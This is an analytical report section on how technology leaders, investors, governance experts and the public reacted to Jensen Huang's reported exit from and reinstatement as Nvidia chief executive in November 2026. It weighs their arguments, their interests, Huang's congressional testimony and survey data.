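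According to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, Huang denied sharing confidential information with Alice Huang and said he did not believe she was a spy, which he repeated in the Senate two days later. He also said that Nvidia had complied with all export controls and had not knowingly diverted chips to China. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing* (Combs, 2026) reported his "firm belief" that the company had not violated US laws. That leaves room for violations he didn't know about, which is reasonable for the head of such a large company but doesn't settle what happened.

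When lawmakers asked Jensen Huang about the extent of his dealings with Alice Huang, he repeatedly answered that he didn't know or didn't recall. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on China, said he had hoped Huang would be "more transparent" and that his credibility on national security had "taken a serious hit". Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness". Jensen Huang left without comment. Honest people forget details, especially over several years, and the chairmen were describing their own impressions of an interview the public hadn't seen. Still, both doubted his candour, which Nvidia's directors had vouched for eight days earlier.

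Edser, Fox and colleagues (2026) reported in *Live* that Huang also appeared in public on 3 December as the only witness at the Senate hearing on export controls. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* compared his House testimony with his earlier remarks on smuggling and national security, and found differences.

It is unclear whether Musk has commented on this testimony. Any comments he made drew far less attention than his 23 November posts. Nothing Huang told Congress undermines Musk's argument that Nvidia needs him, but Huang's gaps in memory make it harder to be sure that Alice Huang learned nothing from him.

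## Where other technology leaders and investors stood

Several well-known founders and investors joined Musk in backing Jensen Huang in November 2026. They mostly praised his ability, and few mentioned the reported relationships with employees. Some of Nvidia's biggest customers were more careful than Musk. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jeff Bezos of Amazon both declined to say whether Huang should return. Specialists in corporate governance, or how directors oversee a company's managers, raised the most detailed objections.

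### The campaigners

Tim Sweeney, who runs Fortnite maker Epic Games, urged the board to keep Huang in a post on Wednesday 11 November, before Huang resigned. He said firing Huang would be "Apple firing Steve Jobs level of idiocy", Lin reported. The post's ID number dates it to 9:40 pm New York time, 78 minutes after Musk wrote that hiring Huang would be an honor. Sweeney credited Huang with driving successive eras of computing, from gaming graphics to AI supercomputers. He called the resignation "a sad day for Nvidia, developers, America, and all humanity", according to GamesRadar+'s *Epic Games boss Tim Sweeney says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang stepping down*. TechRadar's *'Jensen deserves due process, not mob justice'* lists him among those who signed the open letter. Sweeney has a business interest in Nvidia's health because many people play Epic's games on its chips.

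His comparison to Steve Jobs helps Huang less than it seems to. Jobs left Apple in 1985 after losing a fight over how to run the business, and nobody had accused him of breaking a code of conduct. Apple declined without him and recovered strongly after he came back in 1997. But he returned with twelve more years of experience, and he said in 2005 that getting fired was the best thing that could have happened to him.

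After Huang's apology, Bill Ackman, who runs the investment firm Pershing Square, called him an "incredible human" and asked people to support him and his family. This was a personal appeal rather than an argument about who should run Nvidia. Ackman later accused the board of failing to act in shareholders' best interest, according to Constantin. At about 9:28 am on 23 November, judging by the post's number, Ackman wrote, "The wisdom of the crowd prevails." The crowd probably mattered less than the share price and President Trump's intervention. It is unclear whether Ackman's firm owned Nvidia shares.

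Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital was more cautious, at least at first. In his letter of 13 November, he and Gavin Baker asked for a slow decision and accepted that it might go against Huang, although Constantin describes the letter as a request to bring Huang back. Gerstner's own preference was clear by 23 November, when he greeted the news with the word "Unanimous" and an American flag. If Altimeter still owned the 9.4 million Nvidia shares it had reported, that day's rise of about $39 a share added roughly $370 million to their value. Gerstner also knew Huang, who had been a guest on the podcast he presents with the investor Bill Gurley, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang doesn’t care about Sam Altman’s AI hype fears*.

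Travis Kalanick, co-founder of Uber, threatened the most drastic action. He promised to turn up at Nvidia's headquarters with a "wafer-encrusted megaphone", referring to the silicon discs from which chips are cut, and call for a walkout. When Huang returned, Kalanick posted a picture of the megaphone and wrote that he would save it for another day. He was partly joking, but a walkout pressures directors by harming the company, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Huang's supporters were protecting Nvidia.

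Two other reactions contained little argument. Jason Calacanis, a startup investor who co-hosts the technology podcast All-In, celebrated Huang's return with an AI-generated picture of him in a heavenly glow, captioned "GPU Jesus has risen!", according to The Information's *Tech Loves Jensen’s Return. America Does Not*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz posted the scene from "Air" that Musk reposted on 13 November, presumably as a tribute to Huang. The firm invests in AI companies, many of which need Nvidia's chips.

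### The customers who would not take sides

On 16 and 17 November, while Nvidia was looking for a permanent successor to Huang, the news outlet Semafor held a forum for technology executives in Menlo Park, California. *What tech CEOs are saying about the saga around Jensen Huang’s exit* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, collected their comments about him. The executives admired Huang, but those asked about his return avoided answering.

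Altman said he felt "personal strong empathy" for Huang. Altman had been through something similar in 2023, when OpenAI's board removed him and reinstated him within days. He called Huang a hero of his, added that "heroes have flaws" and said he didn't know enough to judge whether Huang should go back. OpenAI depends heavily on Nvidia's chips, and Altman said each company had bet early on the other. A week later, when Huang was chief executive again, Altman posted only "Jensen!"

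Bezos also said he lacked the details. He thought Huang deserved "admiration and respect no matter what". If the board didn't bring Huang back, he said, it should promote someone from inside, because outsiders have a "vanishingly small chance" of succeeding at complex companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had recommended the opposite that weekend. Bezos rejected any comparison with his own departure as Amazon's chief executive in 2021, which he had planned over several years.

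Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expected the scandal to have no effect on the company. He described its relationship with Nvidia as "coopetition", since Amazon buys Nvidia's chips while designing its own, and said they would be partners "either way". Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, said that everyone who had made a name in AI in recent years had Huang to thank. Srinivas did not comment on whether the board should reinstate Huang.

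These answers make it harder to argue that technology leaders defended Huang because they needed his chips. With Huang out of office, demanding his return could have annoyed the directors and his successor. Altman and Bezos may also have been sincere when they said they lacked the facts. Musk is the exception, as a major customer who campaigned openly.

The table compares their positions with those of Musk and Michael Burry, an investor who criticised the board. The last column covers only remarks that news organisations quoted, so the speakers may have said more elsewhere.

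| Speaker | Position | Ground given | Known interest | Spying suspicion or employees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Reinstate Huang | Talent, supplier ties, America's lead in AI | Friend and customer; Nvidia owns SpaceX shares | Did not believe Huang was disloyal; silent on employees |
| Tim Sweeney | Keep Huang | Talent, good of America | Many people play Epic's games on Nvidia chips | Neither |
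| Bill Ackman | Opposed the exit | Character, then shareholder value | Investor; any Nvidia holding unclear | Neither |
| Brad Gerstner | Decide slowly; later cheered the return | Careful process | Large shareholder; had Huang on his podcast | Wanted the facts first |
| Travis Kalanick | Reinstate Huang | None in the quoted posts | No direct tie known | Neither |
| Jason Calacanis | Cheered the return | None, a joke | Startup investor | Neither |
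| Andreessen Horowitz | Apparent tribute | Lasting achievement | Invests in AI companies | Neither |
| Sam Altman | Undecided; later cheered the return | Gratitude | Customer | Only that "heroes have flaws" |
| Jeff Bezos | Undecided; an insider if not Huang | Complexity of Nvidia | Amazon is a customer | Said he lacked details |
| Andy Jassy | Neutral | None | Customer that also designs chips | Neither |
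| Aravind Srinivas | No comment on a return | Talent, good of America | Runs an AI company | Neither |
| Michael Burry | Criticised the board | Weakness of the board | Had bet against Nvidia | Neither |

### Which arguments Musk shared

Musk's main argument was that Huang is talented. Sweeney made the same argument, while Srinivas shared only the praise. Musk's point about suppliers who trusted Huang personally was more specific than anything in the others' quoted remarks. It is also easier to test than the claim that this was a sad day for humanity, because the loss of a supply deal would show up in Nvidia's results.

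Musk agreed on national advantage with Shaun Maguire of Sequoia Capital, whose post called Huang irreplaceable for America's lead in AI. Sweeney and Srinivas also mentioned America, and Srinivas said, "America needs more Jensens." This argument depends on two claims, that Nvidia is stronger under Huang and that a stronger Nvidia is good for the United States. The second claim is true of most of what Nvidia does. But selling advanced chips to China would also make Nvidia stronger, and US export controls exist because the government thinks such sales can harm the country. Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary, made this point at the Semafor forum when she said chip companies "want to sell as much as possible".

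Ackman based his argument on shareholder value. Musk came close to the same argument at the DealBook Summit, when he said that if the directors didn't change their minds, shareholders would have to replace them. The fall in Nvidia's share price lent the argument some support. But directors protecting shareholders must also consider lawsuits, government investigations and staff who might leave because the boss can break the rules. These problems may take years to appear, so one month's share price is a poor guide to them.

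The open letter's organisers defended Huang on the ground of fairness, as did Gerstner and Baker, more carefully. Musk signed the letter but didn't make this argument in his own words. Some people also defended Huang on the ground of privacy. *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros gets* (George, 2026) quotes an unnamed supporter who called Huang's infidelity a matter "between him, his wife, and a reprimand from the board". This view is reasonable for an affair with a stranger but doesn't cover a relationship with a direct subordinate.

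### The case from corporate governance

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a Yale professor who studies chief executives, was among the leading critics of the campaign. He wrote the essay in Fortune on 15 November with Stephen Henriques, Steven Tian and Bill George, the former head of the medical device maker Medtronic. They had supported Altman's return to OpenAI and both Jobs's removal and his return, but they thought Huang's situation was "materially different".

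They objected first that a relationship with the boss compromises a subordinate and makes colleagues wonder who earned a promotion on merit. Nvidia's code of conduct, which opens with a letter from Huang, lists personal relationships as a possible conflict of interest. The essay refers to Huang's affairs with "direct subordinates" in the plural, which went beyond the evidence. News organisations had reported one relationship with a direct subordinate and another with an employee whose position they had not made clear.

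George and his co-authors also cited precedents. HP removed Mark Hurd in 2010 over expense reports that concealed a personal relationship with a contractor, and the boards of McDonald's, Intel and Nestlé removed chief executives over relationships with employees. These cases are good evidence that Nvidia's board did nothing unusual on 12 November, but they don't show that removal is always wise, and none of these men, unlike Huang, had founded the company he ran.

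In the HP case, Oracle's Larry Ellison, a friend of Hurd's, said HP's board had made the worst personnel decision since Apple's board fired Steve Jobs, and Oracle hired Hurd within weeks. Sixteen years later, Sweeney made the same comparison and Musk talked about hiring Huang. Technology leaders were therefore defending executives this way long before Nvidia mattered to AI.

The essay's more serious objection was that Nvidia's record on export controls should alarm Americans whether or not Alice Huang was a spy. It cited shipment records, reviewed by the Wall Street Journal, that linked Megaspeed to nearly $12 billion in orders for Chinese buyers between early 2024 and mid-2025. It also cited documents, seen by Bloomberg, in which a company that Alice Huang founded reportedly told a Chinese credit registry that it held servers with banned Nvidia chips in Shanghai. This evidence is much more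 concrete than the suspicion of spying, but it concerns what customers and other companies did with the chips and doesn't establish that Jensen Huang knew. It does support the argument that a board should find out what he knew before reinstating him.

Two days later, Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian (2026) wrote in Time, in *Why Jensen Huang Should Not Be Reinstated as Nvidia's CEO*, that Nvidia now faced "the defining test of a great company". They had acknowledged Huang's 33 years of work, so they could admire him as much as Musk did and still want him gone. However, their prediction in the Fortune essay that "there is no comeback here" was wrong, as Huang's comeback took eight days.

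### Burry and the critics of the reversal

Nvidia's board reversed itself within a week, and Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, objected to how it did so. Constantin reports that he thought the directors looked weaker and more "craven" (cowardly) than he had realised. A summary published with the article says he called Nvidia craven, but he was criticising the board.

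Burry wasn't a neutral observer either. According to Stocktwits, he disclosed in 2025 that he had bet against Nvidia because he believed the big cloud companies were buying chips earlier than they needed them and that demand would later fall. Anyone who still held such a bet on 23 November lost heavily when the share price rose, but it's not clear whether Burry still held his. His criticism of the board doesn't depend on his motives, since Nvidia's own announcements document the reversal.

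Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was harsher. In *Jensen Huang Reinstated As Nvidia CEO at Behest of President Trump* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called Huang's position at Nvidia a "clear and present danger to national security", but conceded that not having Huang might be the bigger danger. He also admitted that he had confidently predicted Huang would not return, partly because he underestimated how badly Nvidia would do without him.

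Mowshowitz accepted much of Musk's argument about Nvidia's dependence on Huang but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought founders could make themselves impossible to fire by arranging for the company to collapse if they left, and that the campaign rewarded Huang for doing so. This worry about incentives is serious, but Mowshowitz described the arrangement as deliberate, and the public evidence doesn't show that. A founder who likes to decide things himself can make a company just as dependent on him without planning to.

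Others worried about the same dependence in milder terms. Revell (2026) reported in *Are tech founders and CEOs 'too big to fail?'* that experts blamed a lack of succession planning at large technology companies. Anderson (2026) argued in a personal blog post, *Too Important to Fire*, that accountability becomes "somebody else's problem" once Silicon Valley decides it can't do without a founder.

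### Whether leaders were protecting one of their own

On 12 November, Landymore wrote in Futurism that "titans of the industry" were "circling the wagons around one of their own". Landymore's charge is that they defended Huang because he belonged to their group, and that they would have been less forgiving of an ordinary employee or an outsider.

People who have lost control of a company they helped to build may identify with a founder in the same position. Altman openly linked his sympathy to his own experience. Kalanick had resigned as Uber's chief executive in 2017 under pressure from investors, and the company that became PayPal had replaced Musk as chief executive in 2000. Most of the campaigners did not mention the employees in their quoted remarks, although the first report about the employees appeared on the day Sweeney posted.

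The campaigners may also have wanted to discourage other boards from removing their chief executives. According to Josh Marshall's *Techlords and Billionaires Mobilize for Jensen Huang Restoration* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), they argued that Huang's real failure was not controlling his board well enough. Marshall connected this argument with "founder mode", the belief that founders should run their companies directly and with little interference. Some founders protect themselves with shares that carry extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Huang owned only about 3.6 percent of Nvidia and had no such protection, so the directors could push him out. Marshall thought the argument less crazy than it sounds, but he said boards should either exist or not exist, since a board that can't remove the chief executive isn't overseeing him.

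Other facts count against the charge. Bezos, also a founder, didn't call for Huang's return. Gerstner and Baker, whose firms had far more money in Nvidia than most people who signed the open letter, accepted that the board might rule against him. Many of the campaigners probably also believed Huang was extraordinarily good at his job, and Nvidia's growth gives anyone reason to think so. Group loyalty and an honest judgement of his talent would have led to much the same posts, so it's impossible to tell from the posts which mattered more.

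A better test would be how the same people react when an ordinary manager has a relationship with a subordinate. No such comparison is available, but some Nvidia employees suspected a double standard. Critics also asked whether Huang's sex affected how he was treated. Newsweek's *Poll Of The Day* (2026) asked readers whether a woman would have received the same support from Trump, but it was an open website vote and the article gives no result. Hsu's report for NPR is better evidence that people who worked for inclusion in Silicon Valley objected to Huang's return, though it can't show how many.

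### What surveys add, and what posts can't show

Commentators disagreed about how many people in technology supported Huang. George and his co-authors called his defenders a minority who had received "outsized attention". Eight days later, Garfinkle wrote in Fortune that Silicon Valley's founders and luminaries had wanted Huang back all along (*Jensen Huang’s return is what Silicon Valley wanted*, Garfinkle, 2026). Neither claim is based on a count of technology leaders.

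The closest thing to a poll of technology leaders and investors is a survey of 232 Nvidia employees by Blind, an app on which employees discuss their companies anonymously. It found that 88 percent wanted Huang to stay, 11 percent wanted him to resign and 1 percent wanted the board to remove him, according to *88% of Nvidia employees want Jensen Huang to stay* (Mark, 2026). Most of them had probably answered before they heard about Huang's reported relationship with a subordinate, because the survey results and the news of the relationship both came out on 11 November.

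Blind then used an AI tool to analyse 627 public posts that 531 Nvidia employees had written from 12 to 16 November. Kim (2026), in *엔비디아 직원 56% “젠슨 황 복귀 원해”... 차기 CEO 후임 1순위는?*, reported the results:

- 56 percent wanted Huang back.
- 24 percent wanted the board to promote an insider who would continue his plans if he could not return.
- 20 percent preferred an outsider.

The 88 and 56 percent figures measure different things, so they don't show that support fell in a week. Survey respondents said whether Huang should stay, while the analysis sorted posts by what each writer seemed to want, and some of the 24 percent may have preferred Huang too. People who post about their employer are also unlikely to be typical employees. Blind's analyst thought support for Huang came from anxiety that nobody could replace his abilities, which is close to Musk's own argument.

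The American public was much less enthusiastic. YouGov's *54% of Americans think Jensen Huang’s affair with Alice Huang has compromised* (2026) found in a mid-November poll that 54 percent thought the affair had compromised national security and 17 percent thought it hadn't. This measures suspicion, since the respondents had no access to the evidence. YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang was* (2026) found that about twice as many people called the reinstatement a bad idea as a good one. Sixty percent disapproved of Trump's involvement and 19 percent approved, though some of them were no doubt judging Trump more than Huang. Rasmussen Reports' *Nvidia Scandal* described voters' reaction as mixed.

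No comparable poll of technology executives or investors seems to exist, so accounts of the industry's mood rely heavily on posts on X, which is owned by Musk, Huang's loudest supporter. These posts come only from people who chose to speak, and journalists then pick out the ones that are funny or by famous people. Calacanis's "GPU Jesus", for example, was bound to get more coverage than Jassy's "coopetition".

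Many people in the industry said nothing, and their silence is hard to interpret. Some may have agreed with the board and seen no reason to say so. Lawyers may have told others not to comment during an investigation, and some may not have wanted to offend a supplier. After Trump took Huang's side, criticising Huang also meant disagreeing with the president, which is risky for a company that needs export licences or government contracts. It is unclear whether the head of any rival chipmaker objected in public. Such an executive would have known that everyone could see their commercial interest in Huang's departure.
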